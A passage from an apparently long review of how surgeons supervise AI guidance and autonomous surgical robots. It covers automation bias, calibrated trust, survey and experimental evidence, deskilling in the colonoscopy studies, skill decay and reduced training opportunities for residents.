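Showing guidance only on demand gives the surgeon a clear view for the rest of the operation, but the results in the model-head experiment were disappointing. Four of ten participants with on-demand guidance noticed the clip, the same as with a wire-mesh overlay that was always on, compared with nine of ten with no guidance. Khan and colleagues saw no significant distraction with their pedal-operated display, but they looked for it in recordings of the operating room, which wouldn't show what a surgeon had failed to notice on the screen. On-demand guidance also does little to protect against wrong advice, because surgeons are most likely to request it when they are unsure of the anatomy and so least able to recognise a mistake.

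AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident the system is. His experiment didn't test this, and in a 2023 press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, he said the best way to present AI output was still to be explored. A confidence score is useful only if it drops when the software is wrong. The pituitary system averages its confidence over the whole outlined area, which could hide a local error. If 90% of the area scores 95% and the remaining 10%, over an artery, scores 65%, the display shows 92%. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a precise number may also look more certain than the data justify.

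Asking surgeons which display they prefer won't show whether they notice when its guidance is wrong. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* collected clinicians' ratings of different explanations, and acknowledges that people may have been satisfied with an explanation they misunderstood.

Software could go further and withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee-ligament study, the researchers estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not report testing it in surgery. If the software withheld an outline during an operation, the surgeon might think that there was no artery. The display would therefore have to show clearly that the software had withheld an outline.

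Surgeons could also commit to a judgement before they see the advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* proposes recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that hospitals can count how often the AI turns a correct decision into a wrong one. In an experiment it describes, 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their decisions about whether to take a tissue sample were right 69.8% of the time before the AI's advice and 69.2% after it. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who scanned, so advice can be poor because of how the user held the probe. The angle of a surgical camera might have a similar effect.

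The experiment shows that recording first decisions can reveal whether advice helps, but not that doing so protects anyone from bad advice. Recording a first decision seems most promising when the surgeon approves a plan. The surgeon could mark the cystic duct on the screen before the robot's label appears, with a pause if the two disagree. This takes a few seconds and would make the surgeon's judgement somewhat independent of the robot's. It can't work for every movement of a needle, because the surgeon would have to keep predicting what the robot was about to do.

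Training that only explains how AI can fail may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by erroneous advice. Practice with a system that sometimes fails might work better, but it is largely untested for surgeons who supervise robots. A simulator could label the wrong tube in some early exercises and show the surgeon afterwards what they had approved.

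Practice with failures may also help surgeons notice things in plain view by teaching them what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. But Hults and colleagues doubt that training helps people notice truly unexpected events. They suggest a further review by someone with a different task. In an operating room, that could mean asking an assistant to watch the rest of the image while the surgeon watches the robot's needle.

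## Do surgeons trust autonomous robots too much or too little?

A surgeon has *calibrated trust* in a robot when their reliance on it matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Suppose a robot is sewing healthy tissue well, but a surgeon thinks its stitches look too close together, takes over and sews a worse row by hand. That surgeon trusted the robot too little. Another surgeon would be trusting the same robot too much if they let it carry on into inflamed tissue, where its stitches begin to tear out, because it had sewn the last 50 rows without trouble.

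A surgeon whose trust in a robot is moderate overall can still trust it too much in some situations and too little in others. Suppose the robot makes 2 faulty stitches per 1,000 in healthy tissue and 50 in inflamed tissue, while the surgeon makes 10 and 20, and nobody repairs them. Over 1,000 stitches in each kind of tissue, the robot alone would make 52 faulty stitches and the surgeon alone 30. If the surgeon let the robot sew half the stitches in each kind, there would be 41. If the robot sewed all the healthy tissue and the surgeon all the inflamed tissue, there would be 22.

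Surgeons show signs of both too much trust and too little. Some users of navigation systems seem to check them too little. In one experiment, senior surgeons disliked an autonomous camera even though it kept their instruments in view better than they had when controlling the camera themselves.

### What surgeons say and what they do

Researchers can ask surgeons how much they trust a robot and which tasks they would hand over to it, or observe how often they check it, correct it or take over from it. These measures may disagree, because a surgeon who says they trust a robot may still take over at its first odd movement, and one who says they have doubts may stop watching after ten minutes. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing surgeons, because only their behaviour affects the patient.

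Many researchers rely on questionnaires anyway. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on human-robot interaction in general, found that 26.5% of studies used questions written for that study and 20.6% used validated questionnaires. Another 23.5% combined several measures, such as questionnaires and observed behaviour.

Even validated questionnaires about trust can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one about what percentage of the time the robot was reliable and another about whether its movements made the person uneasy. A surgeon could easily find a robot both reliable and unnerving. *When To Seek Help* (2024), on supervised robots outside surgery, avoids some of this confusion by having people report separately how much they trusted the automation and how much they used it.

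In *Robots for surgeons?*, a survey of 197 healthcare workers and potential patients, people who trusted surgical robots more said they were more willing to take part in robotic surgery, and people who feared errors said they were less willing. But trust and willingness were both self-reported in the same questionnaire, so the survey doesn't show how anyone would behave during robotic surgery.

### Navigation users in German hospitals

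The most detailed survey of surgeons' reliance on a machine concerns image-guided navigation. In *Automation in Surgery*, Bahner-Heyne, Röttger and colleagues (2009) analysed answers from 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals. The surgeons answered 48 questions about a navigation system, based on their last five operations with it. On average, they considered the system reliable and trusted it. They were very confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction.

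Navigation depends on calibration, which lines up the scans with the patient's actual position. If the patient or a sensor moves afterwards, the display can show the instrument in the wrong place. Most of the surgeons reported that they repeated the check during long operations, but a minority gave answers that suggest overreliance:

| Surgeon's answer | Number of surgeons |
|---|---|
| Does not repeat the check during a long operation | 42 (about 20%) |
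| Does not check even before a critical step | 7 (3%) |
| Would follow the system over their own assessment | 15 (7%) |

These answers suggest overreliance but don't prove it, because Bahner-Heyne and colleagues did not measure how reliable the systems were. A surgeon who follows the display over their own judgement will sometimes be right, since navigation exists partly because surgeons can lose track of where they are in the body. Skipping the check is harder to defend, but it may rarely lead to a problem. If the calibration slipped in one long operation out of 200, a surgeon who did 50 such operations a year would encounter the problem about once every four years.

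Another ten surgeons (5%) doubted that they would notice a malfunction quickly. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues count this doubt as a possible problem, but the confidence of the other surgeons is at least as worrying. Surgeons and doctors in other experiments have missed objects in plain view and followed wrong advice, so the ten who doubted themselves may have been more realistic.

The survey's recruitment method probably made trust look higher than it was among surgeons in general. The researchers sent five questionnaires to each of 292 department heads and asked them to pass these on to surgeons experienced with navigation. Surgeons who had tried a system and given it up would mostly have been left out, so the survey is poorly suited to finding surgeons who trusted navigation too little. It may also understate overreliance, because surgeons might not want to admit skipping safety checks on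 a form that came from their head of department.

The 38.4% response rate that Bahner-Heyne and colleagues give is the share of hospitals that replied (112 of 292, including 18 that didn't use navigation). Surgeons completed about 15% of the 1,460 questionnaires (five per hospital), though some departments may have had fewer than five suitable surgeons.

The researchers recommend making the checks compulsory, so that surgeons do them regardless of how much they trust the system. They caution that the systems in the survey only provided information, so the results might not apply to machines that take over decisions or control. A surgeon can stop a robot and inspect a stitch, but there may be no way to check the robot's judgement that is as quick as a calibration check.

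### Which subtasks would surgeons hand over?

Recent surveys have asked surgeons a related question, what they want from robots. *Current state and future perspectives of spinal navigation and robotics* (Motov, Butenschoen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of members of AO Spine, an international society of spine specialists. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025) reports a smaller survey by the surgical society SAGES.

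| Function wanted | Share | Sample | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with more of the operation, such as decompression, disc removal or endoscopy | 70% | 424 AO Spine members | 9.9% |
| High precision with control of patient or table position | 63% | Same | Same |
| Additional tools for keyhole approaches | 62% | Same | Same |
| AI with self-updating software | 55% | Same | Same |
| AI-assisted navigation or guidance (ranked as most wanted) | 36% | 55 surgeons | 59.8% |

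The AO Spine percentages leave out the 30 to 40 people who skipped each question. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since people interested in robots were probably more likely to reply. The 271 people who wanted help with more of the operation make up 70% of those who answered, but about 6% of the roughly 4,300 members invited.

None of these answers shows that a surgeon would let a robot work by itself. A spine surgeon who wants robotic help with decompression (removing bone or other tissue that presses on nerves) may want a steadier tool but still intend to guide it. Motov and colleagues also asked when spinal robots would become completely autonomous. The most common answer was within 6 to 10 years (27%), while 22% said never. These answers are predictions about the technology, so they don't measure whether surgeons want autonomous robots.

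Surgeons may avoid robots for reasons other than distrust. When Motov and colleagues asked why departments had no spinal robot, 77% of respondents cited the purchase price and 28% a lack of benefit. Among the 79 respondents who used robots, 70% agreed that the robots made the placement of screws and other hardware more precise, but only 55% agreed that they helped reduce complications. These surgeons may trust a robot to place a screw accurately without believing that greater accuracy always helps the patient.

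Surgeons may also form opinions about AI before they have used it. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, 53 surgeons from five continents watched footage from robotic operations and rated five kinds of AI guidance. They considered guidance useful, especially for recognising anatomy, but 79% had never used such tools during surgery. Their trust could turn out to be justified, but they had little basis for judging how much to trust the tools.

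Surgeons would presumably hand over work that is tedious, easy to undo and far from critical anatomy. Camera control fits this description, because moving the camera is a chore and the surgeon can correct a bad view immediately. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls visualisation and exposure of the tissue natural starting points for autonomy, because automating them would relieve routine burdens without displacing the surgeon's judgement. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* also suggests automating camera positioning and tissue retraction, but adds sealing blood vessels and stapling, which are much harder to undo. It says breathing movements and the nearness of the great vessels are likely to delay autonomy in the chest.

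These are reviewers' opinions, and the AO Spine survey doesn't fit the pattern well. Decompression is irreversible and is done close to nerves, yet it was among the functions respondents most often wanted. Surgeons may most want help where a slip would do the most harm, even if they would also be least willing to give up control there. The patients interviewed by Wu and colleagues similarly accepted a robot controlling the instruments more readily than one controlling decisions that could disable them.

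Surgeons may also prefer to keep a different task from the one a robot does best. Colan and colleagues describe a simulated operation in which people and software shared the work. Participants found controlling the cautery, which burns through tissue, about twice as demanding as controlling the grippers. Teams succeeded every time, with fewer collisions, when a person held the tissue and the software controlled the cautery. The software did best with the cautery, which is harder to undo than holding tissue, but the simulation involved no patient who could bleed.

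A better survey would describe one subtask at a time, such as "the robot clips the cystic duct while you watch", and give the robot's failure rate. Researchers could then see whether surgeons become more willing to let the robot do a subtask as its failure rate falls, and whether they want a larger safety margin near an artery.

### Surgeons who have tried an autonomous camera

People who have used an autonomous assistant have more to base their confidence on. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* (Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues, 2021), ten urologists used a research version of the da Vinci to build part of a replacement bladder from pig bowel. Each did the task twice, once controlling the camera themselves and once with a camera that automatically followed the instruments. They could interrupt the automatic movement with a pedal, but the researchers asked them to do so only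 when the view was poor.

Afterwards, the urologists rated the autonomous camera on a standard usability scale, where a score above 68 out of 100 usually counts as good. The results differed sharply between residents, fellows (here, the less senior specialists) and attendings:

| Result with the autonomous camera | Residents | Fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score | 91 | 73 | 57 |
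| Change in total time | 1 min 49 s faster | 1 min 41 s faster | 2 min 44 s slower |
| Reduction in time with an instrument out of view | 9 min 16 s | 3 min 37 s | 5 min 10 s |

The attendings spent less time with an instrument out of view, so the camera worked as intended. They still worked more slowly and rated it poorly. Da Col and colleagues suggest that years of moving the camera by hand had made the new method disruptive. The attendings may have trusted a good camera too little, or they may have had good reason to object, since a picture can include both instruments and still show the tissue from an unhelpful angle.

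The averages imply that there were only three attendings, and everyone had just five minutes to get used to the system. The usability scale also doesn't measure trust. It would have been more informative to record how often each surgeon pressed the pedal and whether the view was poor at the time, but the researchers didn't. In another experiment with an autonomous camera, the surgeon with 27 years of experience never corrected it by hand, so seniority doesn't always make surgeons reluctant to rely on one.

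Results from other studies are also mixed. Colan and colleagues report that users in an earlier test of the same camera system were most confident under autonomous control. The six people in the pilot study of *AutoCam* tended to rate their own performance lower with the autonomous camera than with the main camera alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Colan and colleagues identify differences in surgeons' preferences as a challenge in 20 of the 32 studies they reviewed. A surgeon who likes a wide view may therefore lose confidence in a robot that keeps moving in close, even if it makes no mistakes.

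Surgeons can also calibrate their trust in a camera more easily than their trust in a robot that sews, because a bad view is obvious at once. A surgeon who comes to rely on the camera after a month of good views has learned little about whether the same robot's stitches will hold.

### Speed and the feeling of control

A surgeon may dislike delegating a task even when it saves time. In *NeuroClick*, Hummel, Burzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 neurosurgeons who operated a surgical microscope during a simulated tissue removal. In one condition, the surgeons changed the microscope's settings by clicking their teeth, which a device worn in the ear detected. In the other, they asked a human assistant to change them.

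The surgeons gave their control over the microscope a median rating of 4 when they used the ear device and 2 when they relied on the assistant. Although they felt less in control with the assistant, they gave both methods a median safety rating of 4. They also finished faster with the assistant, in a median of 136.5 seconds compared with 146.5. Preferences were split, with 30% generally favouring the device and 35% the assistant.

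Surgeons in this experiment delegated to a person, so the results can't show how they would feel about delegating to a robot. The assistant was experienced, had nothing else to do and carried out simple requests such as taking a picture. Several surgeons pointed out that real assistants are often busy. A robot could always be available, but it might misunderstand a request that a colleague would understand immediately. Hummel and colleagues do show why an experiment on autonomous robots should measure speed, sense of control and perceived safety separately. A surgeon might take over from a robot to regain a sense of control, and more evidence that the robot is reliable might not change that.

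### After a failure, and after a long success

Trust can change during a single task. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directed a robot arm as it sorted cargo on a simulated space station and could rate their trust whenever they liked. The robot's reliability varied between trials, and their ratings changed in response to its performance. A questionnaire at the end of an operation could miss such changes.

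How far trust should fall after a failure depends on what the surgeon has already seen. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a robot can estimate its fault rate with a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated fault rate = (faults seen + 1) ÷ (stitches seen + 2)

After 20 good stitches, the estimated chance of a fault is 4.5%, and a fault in the next stitch raises it to 8.7%. After 500 good stitches, the estimate is 0.2%, and a fault raises it to only 0.4%. A surgeon therefore has good reason to become much more cautious when a new robot fails, and less reason when the robot has a long record.

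But the formula treats all stitches alike. If the faulty stitch was the robot's first in inflamed tissue, the 500 good ones in healthy tissue are little evidence that its next stitch in inflamed tissue will hold. The surgeon should become wary of the robot in inflamed tissue and go on using it elsewhere. A surgeon who stops trusting it altogether will override it in the next patient even when it is working well, while dismissing the fault as bad luck may lead to accepting the robot's work when it is failing.

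A long run of success can make surgeons check less, as Parasuraman and Manzey found for users of automation in general. It can also mislead a careful surgeon, who counts only the faults they notice. If a robot makes four faulty stitches in 1,000 and the surgeon notices one, its fault rate will seem to be a quarter of what it is. Some faults may appear only days later, when a join in the bowel leaks, and the surgeon may never connect the leak with a particular stitch. Hospitals could help by giving surgeons regular reports on how their patients fared after the robot's work.

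Some surgical research has followed users' opinions over time. Colan and colleagues describe a camera robot that learned from experience. In later phases, its guidance received better ratings and surgeons intervened less. But the robot was improving as the surgeons got used to it, so their growing satisfaction could have been entirely justified. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of the robot's improvement, researchers would have to follow the same surgeons for months with a robot whose software doesn't change, and compare how often it fails with how often they check it or take over.

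The right amount of trust also depends on how well the surgeon can do the task by hand. In the inflamed-tissue example, taking over is sensible because the surgeon makes 20 faulty stitches per 1,000 and the robot makes 50. If lack of practice raised the surgeon's rate to 60, leaving the stitching to the robot would be safer.

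## Do practising surgeons lose skills?

Surgeons who leave the sewing to a robot may get worse at it, but supervising the robot also takes other skills. They need hand skill to finish a row of stitches, perception to see that a stitch is too shallow, and judgement to decide whether inflamed tissue will hold a stitch. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* similarly separates procedural, perceptual and cognitive skills. A surgeon could lose one of these and keep the others. For example, after a year of watching a robot, they might still spot a shallow stitch at once but be slow to replace it.

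### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on AI and deskilling is about visual detection. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers usually measure how well doctors do this by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies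 after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors, three of them surgeons, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The difference was −6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to −1.6. The fall was uneven across the centres:

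| Centre | Detection before AI | Detection without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, though the study was too small to be sure.

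### What else could have lowered detection

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired. The study had no records of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall. Those records would have helped to test Osmani's suggestion, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers their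 absence important.

The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection because adenomas become more common with age, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. However, they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know the reason for 37% of the examinations. Zhou thinks that differences between the earlier and later patients probably still affected the result.

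Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, more than without AI in the same months but no more than before AI arrived. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Busier schedules or different patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become less attentive, and the software made up for only part of that.

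Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, but not why the average fell across all four. Much of the change also came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

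Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. The study's design supports him, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might search less thoroughly without it. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If the problem is habit, a reminder might be enough to correct it, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

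A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The researchers were more cautious in their reply to critics' letters, saying that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must establish whether the effect is real. In one of these letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors with a reliable tool may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

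The doctors in the Polish study steered the instrument through the bowel themselves rather than supervising an autonomous robot. The study measured detection, so it provides no evidence about hand skill. The closest parallel in robotic surgery would be a surgeon who gets used to software that highlights bad stitches, and then inspects stitches less carefully when the software is off.

### Results from Norway and Japan

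A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
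|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so the trial doesn't rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have mostly ignored it and so never come to rely on it.

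Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

However, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that detection without AI held steady at a Japanese hospital where doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

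Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed in the Japanese results that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that AI draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that unmeasured differences between patients were a more likely cause. This dispute is about what doctors overlook while using AI, so it has little bearing on whether they lose skill.

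Together, the three studies do not settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at detection when they work without it. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, also calls the findings inconsistent.

### Loss of judgement

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual reasons for concern, less practice and more monitoring, which resemble Bainbridge's.

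Direct evidence is scarce. In his review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found that only the Polish study had measured clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. Vaishya and Vaish (2026) make a broader case in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, citing both colonoscopy and doctors who reversed correct diagnoses after wrong AI prompts. But those reversals are automation bias, and the doctors might have judged as well as ever without the AI.

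To show a loss of judgement, researchers would have to test the same surgeons' unaided decisions before and after months of working with AI. Vaishya and Vaish propose something similar for trainees, who would take regular "AI-off" assessments and commit to a diagnosis and a plan by themselves.

If a robot did only the sewing, surgeons would still regularly use much of their judgement, because they would have to identify the anatomy and decide what to join. The judgements most at risk are probably the small ones made while sewing, such as how much tissue to take and how hard to pull. Surgeons make these partly by feel, so the ability to make them may fade along with hand skill.

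### Hand skill after a break

Hand skill fades without practice, at least among people who learned it recently. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 articles because a growing number of trainees take time out for research or parental leave. Speed and accuracy in operating suffered most. The loss depended on how complex the task was, how skilled the surgeon had been and how long the break lasted.

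Practice can prevent the loss. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* compared people who kept practising keyhole tasks at home with people who were supposed to stop. Those who stopped got clearly worse at suturing and at a precise version of peg transfer. Most of them broke the rules by warming up before the tests at three and six months, typically with two runs, so a brief warm-up was evidently not enough to restore the skill.

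Practising with AI guidance need not weaken hand skill if the person still makes the movements. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners who had sewn along a path shown by AI outperformed a control group even after the researchers removed the guidance.

Evidence on qualified surgeons is weaker because much of it is self-reported. The review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* describes a survey of British eye surgeons who returned to cataract surgery after an eight-month pause during the COVID-19 pandemic. Operating difficulties were common (29.1%), especially among less experienced surgeons. Only one in nine respondents had a formal plan for their return. *Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found no earlier study that had objectively measured the pandemic's effect on surgical skill.

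The Australian review also describes an American programme for doctors returning to practice, in which 69% needed structured retraining. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. However, these doctors had stopped practising altogether, while a surgeon who uses a sewing robot would still operate every week.

Records of real operations come closer to that situation. *The effect of time between procedures upon the proficiency gain period* analysed 1,696 keyhole operations to remove the oesophagus, by 148 surgeons. The average gap between a surgeon's operations was 64 days. Each extra day went with 0.6% higher odds of conversion, meaning a switch to open surgery, which adds up to about 20% for an extra 30 days. Patients did better when the gap was shorter than a certain threshold:

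| Outcome | Average rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 5.4% | 60 days |
| Further intervention within 30 days | 8.4% | 80 days |
| Death within 30 days | 3.4% | 80 days |
| Death within 90 days | 5.3% | 110 days |

Forgetting may be only part of the explanation. The surgeons were still learning the operation, so those with long gaps may have learned it more slowly. They may also have worked in hospitals with less experience of caring for these patients after surgery.

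### When open surgery becomes the exception

Around 1990, surgeons began to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery instead of through a large incision. They now open the abdomen mainly when bleeding, inflammation or confusing anatomy makes the keyhole approach unworkable. So they do the open operation less often than their predecessors did, and on harder cases.

Conversions to open surgery can be rare. In the oesophagus operations, a rate of 5.4% implies about 92 conversions among the 148 surgeons, an average of less than one each, although some of the surgeons may also have done planned open operations. It is hard to tell from patients' outcomes after conversion whether surgeons have become worse at open surgery, because these patients were usually in difficulty already.

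Taking over from a robot would resemble a conversion, in that the surgeon would return to the less practised method at a bad moment.

### How often would a supervising surgeon need to sew?

If a surgeon supervised a robot that sews four rows a week and had to finish one row in 100 by hand, takeovers would come about 175 days apart, well beyond every threshold in the oesophagus study. To keep the gap under 60 days, the surgeon would have to sew only about one row in 30 from start to finish, losing little of the robot's benefit.

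This is only a rough guide, since those thresholds come from a long and complex operation and nobody has established one for a row of stitches. Sewing routine rows would also prepare surgeons poorly for a takeover, when they may have to remove a torn stitch and work in damaged tissue. Hospitals could have surgeons practise that on a simulator and record their speed and accuracy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for AI in general, which is to schedule periods of work without it and test performance separately with and without it.

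In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, who points out that new technologies often make old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies that AI is different because people will need to supervise it over the long term. Surgeons will still need to sew by hand as long as a robot sometimes leaves a row of stitches half finished.

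But not every surgeon would have to stay equally good at taking over. If ten surgeons each supervised four rows a week and one colleague did all the takeovers, that colleague would do one about every 17 days. This would work for a half-closed wound that can wait, but if the patient is bleeding, the surgeon already in the room has to start the repair.

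## Do trainees still learn to operate?

A hospital can leave takeovers to one colleague only if someone there has learned to sew wounds. The experienced doctors in the deskilling studies had their skills before the machine arrived, but a resident who joins a department where a robot already closes most wounds may never learn to close one well. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, call this failure to learn "never-skilling" and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. It may also be harder to notice, because a resident who has done little sewing, unlike a surgeon who is out of practice, has no memory of doing it better.

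### Starting with the last row of stitches

Surgeons learn by graded responsibility. A resident does an easy part of a real operation under supervision and moves on to harder parts as they improve. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) imagines a typical case. A senior resident does the delicate dissection around the nerves of the prostate, with the attending's hands in the patient beside hers. The attending then steps back while she closes the wound, and she lets a junior resident sew the last row of stitches.

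The last row suits a beginner because the dangerous work is over, the same movement repeats many times, and the senior resident can see a bad stitch and have it redone. Engineers like the task for similar reasons, since they can specify it in advance, check the result, and expect most failures to do little harm. In an essay for Robohub, Beane reports that many experienced robotic surgeons expected fairly routine parts of operations to be automated soon, so that one surgeon could run several operations at once. He could not see how this would help trainees.

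Some automated tasks, such as aiming CyberKnife's radiation beams, were never done by hand by trainees. But if a robot does a task that beginners learn on, such as sewing the last row of stitches, the junior resident has to start with something harder, without the feel for tissue that the easy stitches would have given them.

### What the console did to training

Surgical training already went through one such change when teleoperated robots arrived. Beane spent two years observing open and robotic operations at five American hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Beane (2022), in *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, counts 94 operations lasting 478 hours, but in The Conversation he writes of "hundreds" of procedures.

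*Shadow Learning* (2018), his main paper on this research, reports that graded responsibility worked well in open surgery but broke down in robotic surgery. An attending who operates through a large incision needs a second pair of hands, whereas the robot lets one person do almost everything from the console. In the robotic version of Beane's example, the same senior resident sits 15 feet from the patient and mostly watches. She would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. The attending knows she needs practice, but he also knows she would be slower and make more mistakes, and he can take back control by tapping a screen. UC Santa Barbara, where Beane worked, quotes him as saying that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

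A minority of trainees learned anyway, in three ways. Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, and neglected the rest of their training. Some practised in their spare time with simulators and videos, including one resident who watched an hour-long recording about 200 times. Others found operations where they could struggle with little supervision, such as those led by a prominent surgeon who was responsible for several patients at once. Operating with so little supervision often broke hospital policy, and it exposed patients to surgeons working near the limit of their ability.

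The early specialists matter most for supervised autonomy, because they were good with the machine and had less experience operating without it. When something goes badly wrong in a robotic operation, such as a nicked vein, the surgeon may have to undock the robot and open the patient. Beane writes that his data "strongly suggest" the early specialists would not be adequately prepared to do this. He observed and interviewed residents but did not test their skill, so this is an informed judgement.

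In the hospitals Beane studied, the robot made no decisions of its own. Residents lost practice because the attending no longer needed their help, and the attending got that practice instead. A robot that sutures by itself would deprive both of practice at suturing.

### How much trainees operate now

Robots record who moves the instruments, so researchers no longer have to rely on observation or memory. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 59 operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023. In each, an attending and a trainee sat at linked consoles. The researchers calculated the trainee's share of the time spent using the instruments and of the distance the robot's arms travelled.

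| Trainees and part of the operation | Share of time | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents, whole operation | 2% | 0% |
| Senior trainees, whole operation | 23% | 15% |
| Senior trainees, dividing a ligament below the lung | 42% | 39% |
| Senior trainees, freeing the pulmonary artery | 14% | 10% |

Senior trainees did at least half of the operation in only 6 of their 42 cases when measured by time, and in 2 when measured by distance. They did the most in the simplest step and the least around the artery, as expected under graded responsibility. But these trainees were in at least their sixth year after medical school, and some would soon be operating without an attending.

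The low figures partly reflect which trainees and operations the study counted. Four of the eight senior trainees were specialising in emergency surgery and were only visiting the department. The researchers also left out wedge resections, which are simpler operations that attendings hand over more readily.

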